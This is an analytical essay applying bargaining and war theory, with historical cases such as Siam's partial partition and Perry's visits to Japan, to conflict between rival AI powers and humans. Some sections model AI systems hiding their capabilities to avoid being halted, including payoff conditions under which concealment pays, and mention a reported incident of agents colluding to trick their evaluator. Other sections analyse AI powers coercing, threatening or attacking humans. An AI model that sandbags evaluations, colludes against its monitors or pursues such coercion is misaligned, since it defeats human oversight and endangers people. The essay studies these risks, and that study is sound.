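In August 1894, his successor, Lord Kimberley, compared three options. Britain could let France have most of Siam and take the Malay Peninsula for itself. It could seek a joint guarantee of Siam's independence, preferably with France alone. Or it could make Siam a protectorate, which would need a considerable military force. He preferred the guarantee but doubted France would accept one. The next spring, he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy Mong Sing, a small capital on the French side of the Mekong, so that Britain could offer to withdraw them in exchange.

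The two governments signed an agreement in January 1896. According to Hansard, George Curzon, a junior minister, told Parliament that they had used the same form of agreement for African territories in 1890. Under the text in The London Gazette, neither could send forces into central Siam without the other's consent, obtain privileges there that the other did not share, or help a third power do either. In a despatch published with the agreement, Salisbury explained that Britain had chosen this area because of its commercial interests there. He insisted that the agreement did not weaken Siam's rights to the rest of its land.

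He had admitted privately that the Siamese might think he was abandoning everything else to the French. The Siamese legation soon tested his assurances by advertising for Englishmen to work as officials in the east of the country, and the Foreign Office warned it that Britain would not allow this. Britain and France had promised only to stay out of the centre, not to defend it.

In 1904, Britain and France confirmed their agreement in the *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides*, which recognised British influence to the west of Siam's central basin and French influence to the east. France obtained Battambang and Siemreap in 1907, although Britain had threatened war over them in 1893. Britain took four Malay states in 1909. In return, according to the reference series Country Studies, Siam received a railway loan and legal jurisdiction over British subjects. Once the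 rivals had agreed on what each could take, Siam could no longer rely on one to keep the other out.

### What separated survival from partition

The partition game assumes that the powers get nothing from leaving the weaker side alone. This was roughly true of Poland in the end, but not of central Siam. If peaceful trade and a quiet border had been worth 2 to each empire, and a partition only 1, both would have preferred to hold back. Each would still have needed some assurance that the other would do the same, which the agreement of 1896 provided. A breach would have been easy to see, since an army cannot enter a river valley unnoticed.

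The settlement saved Siam's core partly because both empires could take land elsewhere in the country. This makes the case less encouraging for humans, because Siam lost most of its outer regions.

Some scholars give Siam itself more of the credit. *Survival through Reforms* (Haggard and Kang, 2025) traces its survival to both location and reform, because its central position gave it time to strengthen its government and remove pretexts for colonisation. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), in which a book's editors discuss eight states that stayed independent, goes further. It attributes survival to diplomacy, concessions, social cohesion, resistance and modernisation, not to favourable geography.

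A study of surviving states cannot show that these policies worked unless states without them did worse. Poland reformed but still lost its independence. Burma, another of Siam's neighbours, built railways, telegraph lines and modern schools under King Mindon, but Hopper recounts that Britain still annexed the rest of the country in 1885. Reform may have helped Siam mainly because Britain and France already had reasons to hold back.

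Siam could also use one rival against the other. When rumours reached London in July 1894 that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate, the British were alarmed enough to warn France and replace their representative in Bangkok. They suspected that Siamese officials had been feeding the representative frightening stories. Humans could also threaten to cooperate with a rival AI power, as Thompson's miners do when they move their zinc. The threat works only if humans have something that would make the rival stronger.

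The conditions that saved central Siam may not last for humans. AI powers would lose their commercial reason to spare humans once machines could more cheaply produce whatever humans had supplied. They might still value human territory as a buffer, or prefer that humans run a power grid or communications network that neither power wants the other to control. But powers that share cables and data centres may have no border for humans to occupy, and a cyberattack is much harder to see coming than an army.

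Since 1945, violent state death has almost stopped, even for small and weak states. The student notes put the annual risk at about 6% of its earlier level and list several possible causes, including the stability of the Cold War and the rising cost of occupation. Fazal, in *State Death*, attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States has enforced. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she described Ukraine as a kind of buffer between Russia and NATO and said she did not necessarily expect the norm to last forever. Humans could benefit from a similar norm among AI powers, but at least one power would have to want it and be strong enough to punish the others for breaking it.

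## Agreements that AI systems can make with each other but not with humans

Two AI powers that distrust each other may leave humans alone because neither dares send its forces elsewhere. If they could bind themselves to an agreement, they could divide what humans hold, or settle their own disputes and face humans as a bloc. Writers on AI have proposed several ways for AI systems to make binding agreements. Humans could use almost none of them, so AI powers might be at peace with each other without having a reliable agreement with humans.

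### Programs that read each other

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a truce or strike. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair, and the payoffs come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

| | B keeps the truce | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the truce** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

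This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each power gets 1 more by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike and get 0, although both would rather keep the truce. Promises don't help, because each power would gain by breaking its own.

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both powers submit a program that keeps the truce if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. The programs match, so both keep the truce and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes, which leaves B with at most 0. Neither power can gain by changing its program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The truce needs no court or police force to enforce it. But two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium, so the powers still have to coordinate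 on the better equilibrium.

Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, since one extra space in the text would start a war. Later programs check what the other program will do instead of comparing its text. One of them strikes unless it can prove that the other will keep the truce. Two copies of this program both keep the truce if they can search through long enough proofs, as Duclaux and colleagues confirmed with proof-checking software. This looks circular, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists.

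*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses another program, which needs no proofs. A small fraction of the time, say 5%, it keeps the truce without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs keeps the truce without simulating further and the rest copy it. At 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average. A power that always strikes would find such a program keeping the truce 5% of the time, so it would get 0.15 on average instead of 2.

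With three powers, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* offers a way to stop this. It also extends program equilibrium to players with secrets by letting a program reveal information only if certain conditions are met, which might ease the information problem. Japan could not prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without giving away its plan of attack. An AI power might show its plan to a program that could use it only to work out a settlement, whereas a human negotiator could not forget the plan after seeing it.

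### What humans could submit

Humans make conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side commits on condition that the other does. But courts usually enforce contracts, and no court could force an AI power to honour one.

To take part in a program equilibrium, humans would have to submit something that an AI power could read and that determined their actions. A human brain can't serve this purpose. Duclaux and colleagues mention constitutions and company bylaws as possible substitutes, but officials can ignore or amend a constitution.

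Humans could instead let a program act for them. Suppose they own a power station that an AI power needs. They could put it under the control of a program that supplies electricity as long as the AI power leaves their cities alone, and wrecks the station otherwise. This would work only if humans couldn't overrule the program, since the AI power might otherwise expect them to lose their nerve. They would therefore have to give up control of the station, which is their source of leverage. They would also have to check the AI power's own program, which would probably require a capable AI system that was on their side.

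Even then, humans might get poor terms. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others combined to minimize its payoff. Such programs help the parties keep a bargain, but they don't give a weak party a larger share. For humans facing several AI powers, the guaranteed minimum could be close to nothing, so an outcome in which the AI powers keep the peace with each other and humans hand over nearly everything would meet Tennenholtz's condition.

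### Merging into a joint successor

AI powers might also merge. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that do. He noted that companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with secrets. A merger avoids some of these problems, but then the owners have to make sure that the people running the larger company serve their interests. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

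The two AIs, A and B, could agree on a design for a successor, build it where both could watch, and transfer their resources to it a little at a time. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, war is worth 48% of the resources to A and 32% to B. If they split the 20% they save evenly, the successor would devote 58% of the resources to A's goal and 42% to B's. The merger would also prevent A from growing stronger and demanding more later, because A would no longer exist as a separate power and any growth would belong to the successor.

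Dai later considered what this could mean for humans in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Humans would have few useful skills to offer, Hanson argued, but they could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone laws they shared with humans.

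His conclusion depends on how far the merging goes. If AI powers stayed separate, or if the successor was a large group of systems, they might still need rules about property, but those rules might recognise only AI systems as owners. If all the AI powers merged, the balance of power would also end, and humans could no longer play one power off against another.

Humans could ask the AI powers to give human goals some weight in the successor. Humans disagree about those goals, but they would first have to state them precisely and then check that the successor had them. Even then, the AI powers would have no reason to agree unless they cared about humans or humans had leverage. Humans also can't fully merge, since they would go on living with their own interests after the AI powers had shut themselves down.

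An AI system that represented humans might do better in these talks. But Dai thinks that an AI that lets humans shut down both it and any successor it creates could not merge with one that doesn't. The other AI would hardly want humans to be able to shut down their joint successor. So the AI systems that humans could most easily trust to represent them might be the ones that no AI power would merge with.

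### Why AI powers might fail to agree

All this assumes that AI systems can tell what other AI systems will do. Language models are already fairly good at predicting what short programs will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested them on 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

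An AI power might not need to be certain of its partner before joining an attack. In the partition game, being more than two thirds sure would be enough. But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to fool a reader, and a rival might well try to. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told models to use deception in games of this kind, the models wrote misleading code, although it gained them little.

A bigger difficulty is that today's AI systems make their decisions in neural networks, which are far harder to read than code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, reading makes no difference. Both powers then strike, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Testing a rival's system doesn't solve this if the system can recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently later. Still, in experiments by Duclaux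 and colleagues with a set of eight programs, cooperation mostly rose as each program learned more about its opponent.

An AI power could hand the decision to a short program that its rival can read. But it would face the same problem as the humans with the power station, because the program isn't binding if the AI's own neural network can overrule it. A jointly built successor might avoid this, but if the successor was also a neural network, both sides would have to be sure what their training had produced.

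AI powers might also cooperate because they are alike. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies this form of cooperation, which requires much less than reading the other side's whole program. Two powers that ran versions of the same model might each expect the other to reason as it did. Humans are not close copies of any AI system, so this form of cooperation would exclude them.

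Commitments can also clash. Suppose a trusting program, which keeps the truce unless it can prove that the other side will strike, meets the cautious program from earlier, which strikes unless it can prove that the other side will keep the truce. Duclaux and colleagues show that the cautious program strikes while the trusting one keeps the truce, so the trusting side gets −1. Two copies of the trusting program fight each other, because the circular reasoning that lets two cautious programs prove that they will cooperate also lets two trusting ones prove that they will fight.

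The merger example assumed that A and B would split the 20 points they saved evenly, but they could also fight over how to divide them. B might think an even split is fair, while A might think the gains should be divided in proportion to strength, which would give A 12 points and B 8. If each builds a program that refuses anything less than what it considers fair, they demand 22 points between them and end up at war, even if both can read the other's program perfectly and understand exactly why they are about to fight. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't help, because it allows either division. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help either, since neither side is wrong about the facts.

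But the damage may be limited. B could accept A's offer of 8 points at random, with a probability slightly below five in six. A would then expect a little under 10 points from insisting on 12, so it would do at least as well by offering an even split. Even if A insisted on 12, they would usually avoid a war. Humans might benefit if AI powers failed to agree on how to divide human property, but a war between those powers could destroy much of what people need to live.

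### How language models bargain

In experiments, capable AI negotiators sometimes miss deals that would benefit both sides. Language models bargained as buyers and sellers in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 96.7% of such deals as a buyer but only 91.7% as a seller, the lowest rate of any seller.

Conceding slowly still helped it keep 72.6% of the gains from the sales it did make. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and kept only 24.3%. OpenAI's o3 opened by asking for about three times its costs, compared with about twice for the other models, but still closed most deals and took a large share. If this carried over to talks with humans, an AI power could bargain hard without much risk of losing the deal.

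AI systems can agree often and still bargain badly. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes negotiations among several parties, each of which had a fallback if the talks failed. When GPT-5.4 Mini answered without reasoning first, it reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but in about two thirds of cases somebody accepted less than their fallback. Grok 4.1 Fast never made this mistake when it reasoned first, but it agreed only 41.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% when it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed 94.5% of the time with hardly any bad deals. Good agreements therefore seem to have been available nearly every time, and Grok missed more than half of them when it reasoned first.

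*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a theoretical benchmark in which perfectly rational agents with private information settle within two rounds whenever there is something to gain. How often and how quickly the models settled varied considerably between tiers of model. Buyers in experiments like these can't seize the goods, so the experiments don't show whether a model would settle if it might win a fight.

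### How language models escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but didn't have to do it. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

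Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

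Models did not reliably stay peaceful when they played against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they suggest that being identical is not enough to make two models cooperate if they tend to escalate.

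Announcements were a poor substitute for binding commitments. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the highest levels of violence, it went further than it had announced 60% of the time. So a rival that had learned to trust Claude early in the game could be badly surprised later.

A model that looks peaceful in one setting can also be aggressive in another. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint, which gave way when it faced certain defeat by a fixed date. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

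The game probably encouraged some of the aggression. Payne gave one side a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so a compromise that left both states fairly well off would have had little value. The games did not test whether AI powers could avoid war by inspecting each other or building a joint successor, because the models could do neither.

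The models also had nothing of their own to lose. An AI power that stood to lose its computers and its future might be far more careful, or it might carry over habits from its training, as these models seem to have done. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

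Some evidence of how AI systems coordinate comes from outside such games. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others, although this seemed to go against their individual interests. These agents apparently shared a goal, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rivals with different goals could reach a settlement. But if several AI powers ran copies of one model, they might be able to cooperate similarly without a formal agreement.

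## Uncertainty about strength and submission after a show of capability

AI powers may be able to judge one another's strength by reading each other's programs or running tests. Humans would have much less information and might badly overestimate how well they would do in a war. They could then refuse terms better than anything they could win by fighting.

### When both sides are optimistic

Call the AI side's estimate of its own chance of winning a, and the humans' estimate of their own chance h. The AI side's minimum demand is then a(1 − d) and the human minimum is h(1 − d). Both fit within the total only if

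(a + h)(1 − d) ≤ 1

When the two sides agree on the odds, a and h add up to 1 and a deal always exists. When both are optimistic, a and h add up to more than 1, and a deal exists only if war would destroy at least as much as the excess.

In an example Wei Dai gave in his exchange with Barnett, the AI side thinks it will win with 99% probability, while humans put their own chances at 50%. If war would destroy a fifth of everything (d = 0.2), the AI side wants at least 79.2% and humans want at least 40%. These demands total 119.2%, so no deal is possible until humans lower their estimate to 26%, at which point they would accept 20.8%.

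If war would destroy about a third of everything, humans could believe they had a 50% chance of winning and peace would still be possible. If war would destroy only 2%, their estimate would have to fall to about 3%. So as AI powers find less destructive ways to win, a smaller overestimate by humans is enough to start a war.

Dai's humans might still submit if they counted their own deaths among the losses from war, as they would in Fearon's version of the model. If they valued those losses at half of all resources, they would expect to gain nothing by fighting and would accept almost any offer. Overconfidence is most dangerous when people also expect to lose little in a war.

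Dai presented the example as a case of human irrationality. More careful humans would ask why an opponent that seemed well informed was so willing to fight, and would lower their estimate if they could rule out a bluff.

### Why AI strength is hard to judge

Goldstein argues that humans and AI are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war. Researchers often measure AI systems by the share of test questions they answer correctly, and there is no obvious way to turn such a score into the odds of winning a war. The war might be a struggle for control of information or large parts of the internet, which has few precedents. Chemical and biological weapons may not harm machines, so an AI side would have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Like Dai, Goldstein points out that humans and AI would have no earlier wars to learn from.

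AI systems are also hard to predict. Their designers can't tell in advance how they will pursue a goal, and a system that has been tested may still behave unexpectedly in a new situation. It may also make decisions far faster than people can, with effects on a war that are hard to estimate.

All this makes the odds uncertain, but two sides can be equally uncertain and still arrive at similar estimates. Goldstein recognizes this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Each may bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody has a good idea of what AI can do. Many people also assume that AI will always be obedient, so they may not see it as an opponent and may in effect put their chance of victory at 100%. If AI put its chance at 99%, a deal would be possible only if war would destroy about half of everything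 or more.

To reduce the disagreement, he suggests better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI systems. He also suggests designing these systems to analyse data much as people do.

### If AI is far stronger

Goldstein is writing about AI of roughly human-level power, and some of his reasons are weaker when the gap in power is much larger. A chess player can't predict the moves of a much stronger program but can still predict who will win. Similarly, humans might not know how an AI power would defeat them but still be sure that it would. The AI side should find humans fairly easy to assess, because humans have left detailed records of their armies and how they fight.

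But humans would first have to know that the AI was so much stronger, and that would still be hard to establish without past wars. Tests designed for weaker systems might not help much. People who had never seen the AI win or lose anything important could remain overconfident. Bargaining can fail even if only one side is wrong. In Dai's example, the AI side's 99% estimate may be exactly right.

Even if both sides agreed on who would win, they could disagree about how much damage humans would do while losing. Suppose they agree that the AI side has a 99% chance of winning, but humans think a war would destroy 10% of all resources and the AI side thinks it would destroy 1%. Humans would calculate that the AI side should settle for about 89% of the resources, and might offer that much. The AI side would want at least 98%, so the offer would fail. A deal is still possible, since humans expect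 to get less than 1% from a war. The AI side could reply with its own terms, but humans might well think it was bluffing.

### What a demonstration can do

If an AI power's claims of strength are not believable, it can demonstrate its strength instead. A demonstration is convincing only if a much weaker power couldn't carry it out. For example, an AI power that cut a city's electricity for one minute, at a time it had announced the day before, would leave little doubt that it controlled the grid.

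A show of capability is also more likely to make the weaker side submit if the power can repeat it. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, some Japanese military leaders argued that the Americans could not have many more atomic bombs.

Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of everything and that humans put their chance of winning at 50%, when it is really 1%. The AI side expects 79.2% from a war. If a demonstration lowers the human estimate to 5%, humans will accept 4%, and an AI side that makes the only offer can keep 96%. Humans then submit without a fight, and they are better off than if they had fought, because they could have expected only 0.8% from the war.

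An AI power may want to show its strength even when there is no danger of war. Humans who put their chances of winning at 20% would hold out for 16% of the resources. Lowering their estimate to 5% would let the AI power keep 12 percentage points more, so any demonstration that used up less than that would be worthwhile. Humans who slightly overestimate their chances get better terms than humans who estimate them accurately, as long as the overestimate isn't large enough to cause a war.

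A demonstration can also be the start of an attack. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that military moves reveal capability, but are also costly in themselves and change the distribution of power. For example, an AI power that takes over the electricity grid to prove its capability also gains control of the grid.

Showing strength also does nothing to convince humans that they will be safe if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a successful threat needs a believable promise of restraint, and that greater power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder. They report support for this from a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. Their advice to powerful states is to build up a reputation for restraint, which an AI power that had only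 recently become strong would not have had time to do. (Whether it would come back later with larger demands is a commitment problem.)

### Perry in Japan

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought four warships, two of them steamers, into the mouth of Edo Bay. Japan had kept most Westerners out for more than two centuries. Japanese officials told him to go to Nagasaki, the port where they dealt with foreigners. He refused, sent boats to survey the bay, and handed over a letter from the American president. Then he left, promising to return with a larger force for an answer.

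Perry came back in February 1854 with about twice as many ships. Japan signed a treaty on 31 March without fighting a battle. The treaty opened two ports where American ships could get supplies, promised help to shipwrecked sailors and allowed a consul.

The Japanese government already half believed that it couldn't resist a Western navy, and Perry's squadron gave it more evidence. The government knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier, and that Edo, now Tokyo, depended on food that arrived by sea. Perry also asked for fairly little. His treaty didn't open Japan to general trade, so giving in would harm Japan much less than a war.

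In 1858, Japan agreed to much harsher terms, which required it to open more ports, limit its tariffs and exempt Americans from its courts. The American negotiator, Townsend Harris, relied largely on warnings about Britain and France, which were then fighting China. The Japanese had by then seen enough of Western power that warnings could do much to persuade them.

Between Perry's two visits, the Japanese also began building gun batteries in the bay and lifted a ban on large ships. Half a century later, Japan had a navy that could defeat Russia's. Humans might respond to a demonstration with similar countermeasures, such as disconnecting their power stations from the internet. But they would find it much harder to catch up than Japan did, because Japan could buy ships and hire instructors from the West, while AI powers might be improving faster than humans could learn.

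### Why an AI power might not show its strength

Countermeasures are a particular problem for a power whose strength depends on a secret. Suppose an AI power has found a flaw in the software that human armies use. Humans believe the power has a 60% chance of winning, which would be correct without the flaw, but the flaw raises the chance to 99%. If the power uses the flaw to prove its strength, humans will repair the flaw.

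If war destroys a fifth of the resources (d = 0.2), humans who put their own chance of winning at 40% will want at least 32% of the total. A deal therefore leaves the AI power with at most 68%, whether or not it shows them the flaw. A surprise attack is worth 79.2% to the AI power, so it does better to keep the flaw secret and attack, even though both sides are rational and war is destructive.

Other demonstrations would do the harm they were supposed to prevent. An AI power couldn't easily prove that it had made a deadly virus without infecting somebody. In June 1945, scientists advising the US government on the atomic bomb reported that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Officials also worried that a bomb might fail to go off during a demonstration.

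These problems don't apply to every kind of strength. An AI power could build a large factory in a week, in full view, without hurting anyone or revealing a flaw that humans could fix. Humans would find it harder to infer from this how a war would go, but after seeing several such feats, they would probably conclude that they would lose.

### Hiding strength from humans who could halt AI

An AI power has another reason to conceal its strength if humans can still stop it. Mohseni models this with an AI that is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned. A highly capable AI can show or hide its capability, while one with low capability can only appear weak. Humans see the result of an evaluation and decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue.

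Let V be what the AI gains if humans let it continue, ζ the cost of hiding its ability, and η the probability that the evaluation detects the concealment. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, hiding pays whenever

ζ < (1 − η)V

With V at 10, ζ at 1 and η at 50%, an AI that hides gains 5 on average and gives up 1. An AI that cared nothing for humans would have reason to be honest only if evaluators caught more than 90% of attempts.

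In this model, aligned AIs also hide their abilities, since they too want to continue. Humans then learn little from the evaluation about how capable an AI is, and catching an AI doing this is no evidence that it is misaligned. Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately do badly on ability tests, though this doesn't show how often models would do so by themselves.

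The result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common, because otherwise humans would stop trusting AIs that look weak. Suppose letting a weak AI continue is worth 2 to humans, and letting a highly capable one continue is worth −6 on average. If evaluators catch half of the highly capable AIs that hide their strength, humans will keep trusting weak-looking AIs as long as no more than 40% of all AIs are highly capable. Above that level, the model has no stable outcome in which each type of player always does the same thing.

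The incentive reverses if humans would let a highly capable AI continue, because hiding then has a downside and no benefit. Humans might let it continue because they trust it. For example, if an aligned, capable AI would bring humans a gain of 4 and a misaligned one a loss of 16, they would let capable AIs continue as long as the chance of misalignment was below 20%.

An AI power could also show its capability because humans had lost the ability to halt it. In Mohseni's model humans can always halt AI, but the same reasoning applies if they can't. An AI power that no longer feared being halted could also hope to frighten humans into submission, so it might look weak for years and then reveal its strength all at once. Until then, humans would keep overestimating their chances in a war. The most dangerous time might be when an AI power already expected to win but humans could still halt it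 if they knew, because correcting their mistake would give them a reason to halt it.

Mohseni recommends against halting an AI because of its capability alone. AI systems would then have less reason to hide their capability, provided they believed a capable AI could meet humans' other conditions. This result complicates Goldstein's proposal for better tests, because tests reduce disagreement about strength only if they catch most concealment, and how much AI systems conceal depends partly on what humans do with the results.

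### Why threats by strong states often fail

Perry's success makes submission look easier than it usually is. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something, such as giving up land, and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats made during a war and threats against rebels. He counted a threat as successful only if the other state complied in full without the challenger having to impose its demands by force.

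| Threats | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger had the smaller military budget | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other combinations of nuclear status | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

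Demonstrations were associated with success, as one would expect if they change people's minds. But states with more military power did worse at coercion. A critic at Duck of Minerva objected that such findings would mean weakness is an asset in coercion, contrary to 2,000 years of research on international relations.

The critic is right to doubt that weakness helps. Sechser's figures are simple comparisons that don't adjust for other differences between the cases. A very strong state often gets its way without making a threat, so its open threats may be aimed mostly at governments that have already decided to resist. It may also demand more. Governments probably mobilise when they are serious, so the show of force may not be the only reason their threats worked.

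*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers an explanation for why strong challengers' threats can fail that doesn't require weakness to be an advantage. A state that gives in to one threat may acquire a reputation for giving in, which invites more threats. The challenger can make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much their targets care about reputation, so they demand too much or offer too little.

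Suppose an AI power demands resources worth 2, and humans would lose 5 by resisting. The AI power expects them to agree. But if giving in would create a 50% chance that each of four other AI powers also demands 2, humans would expect to lose 6 by agreeing, so they refuse. A demand for slightly less than 1 would have succeeded. The AI power misjudged how much humans would lose by submitting, though both sides may have judged the military odds perfectly.

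Sechser illustrates his argument with Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939. Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares that crisis with Ukraine in 2022. In both, Russian threats failed, and the invasion that followed went much worse than expected. The Finns lost more land in 1940 than Stalin had first demanded but kept their independence, so refusing was not obviously a mistake.

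Strong challengers' demands may also fail more often because a refusal hurts them less. Suppose a demand for 10 has a 60% chance of success, while a demand for 6 is certain to succeed. The larger demand is worth 8 on average to a challenger that would gain 5 from the war after a refusal, but only 4 to one that would lose 5. The stronger challenger therefore makes the larger demand, even though it knows it will often have to fight. An AI power that could defeat humans with few losses would have the same reason to risk asking for too much.

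Even a believable threat does not always make the weaker side submit. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Saddam Hussein believed before the 2003 invasion that the United States would attack Iraq, and he chose to resist anyway. Humans might also resist AI powers on principle.

Reputation may not matter much between humans and vastly stronger AI powers. A reputation is worth protecting only while others are unsure what its owner will do. If every AI power already knew that humans would give in, refusing one demand would not deter the next. An AI power that understood people well might also judge their concern for reputation more accurately than Stalin did. Sechser's mechanism therefore seems most relevant while humans can still do some damage and AI powers are still learning how humans respond.

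### Demonstrations in front of rivals

In a balance of power, rival AI powers would see any demonstration that humans saw. A method for breaking into human networks might also work against a rival, but a rival that had seen it could copy it or find a defence. An AI power would keep the method secret if showing it would gain 12 in better terms from humans but lose 15 in advantage over rivals.

But a power might intimidate humans without using its best methods. Perry's steamers impressed the Japanese, but Britain and Russia learned almost nothing new from them about American strength. AI powers could likewise use abilities that they all had and knew about. A balance of power may therefore affect which abilities they show to humans more than whether they show any. The greater danger is that a rival mistakes the display for preparation to attack it, although announcing the display beforehand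 would help.

Rivals may also share the benefits of a show of capability. A Russian squadron reached Nagasaki about a month after Perry's first visit, and Britain and Russia both signed treaties with Japan within a year of Perry's treaty. If humans who had submitted to one AI power were likely to submit to the others, each power would have some reason to wait for another to spend resources on a demonstration.

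Humans could also learn from an AI power's rivals. A rival that stood to gain if humans halted the power might tell them what it was hiding. In the earlier example, if this raised the chance of detection from 50% to 95%, the power would gain only 0.5 on average from hiding and still lose 1, so hiding would no longer be worthwhile. The rival might also expose a bluff. But humans would have to allow for false accusations, and all the powers might keep quiet if each had something to hide.

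Rivals who are watching also make it harder for an AI power to back down. Suppose humans refuse its demand, and fighting them would leave it 1 unit worse off than backing down. If no rivals were watching, it would back down. But if rivals would see this as weakness and press demands that left it 2 units worse off, it would do better to fight. Humans who understood this would take its threats more seriously, but those who didn't might refuse because they thought it was bluffing, and end up in a war that the AI power would also rather have avoided.

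## Rising AI power and promises that cannot be kept

Even humans who judged an AI power's strength correctly might attack it if it was getting stronger, because they would still have a good chance of winning now and would expect poor terms later. Such a preventive attack results from a commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee from the rising side to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once that side was dominant.

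### Powell's condition

Powell considers two sides that have new resources to divide each period. If the declining side fights now and wins, it keeps everything from then on, except what the war destroys. If it waits, it can get at most all of the current period's resources, plus whatever the rising side can credibly promise for later. It attacks if fighting is worth more than that total.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of everything (d = 0.2) and that the human chance of winning, now h, will fall to 5% in the next period. Assume for now that there are only two periods, which count equally and have resources worth 1 each. Humans who win a war today get 0.8 in each period, so fighting is worth 1.6h to them. If they wait, they get at most 1 now. In the next period, a war would be worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to them, and an AI power that makes the only offer will leave them no more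 than that. So they attack if

1.6h > 1 + 0.04

which means that their chance today must be above 65%.

Now suppose the future is endless and humans value each period at 90% of the one before. Winning today is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 to them, so fighting is worth 8h. Waiting brings at most 1 now and 0.04 in every later period, for a total of 1.36, so the threshold falls to 1.36/8 = 17%.

These thresholds assume that the AI power will later keep everything saved by avoiding war. Powell's general condition is harder to meet, because it requires that even the largest promise the rising side would keep is too small to prevent war. With a 95% chance of winning, the AI power could get 76% by fighting, so it could credibly promise humans the other 24%. If humans expected to get that 24%, they would attack only above the higher thresholds in the last column.

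| How humans value the future | Threshold if humans later get 4% | Threshold if humans later get 24% |
|---|---|---|
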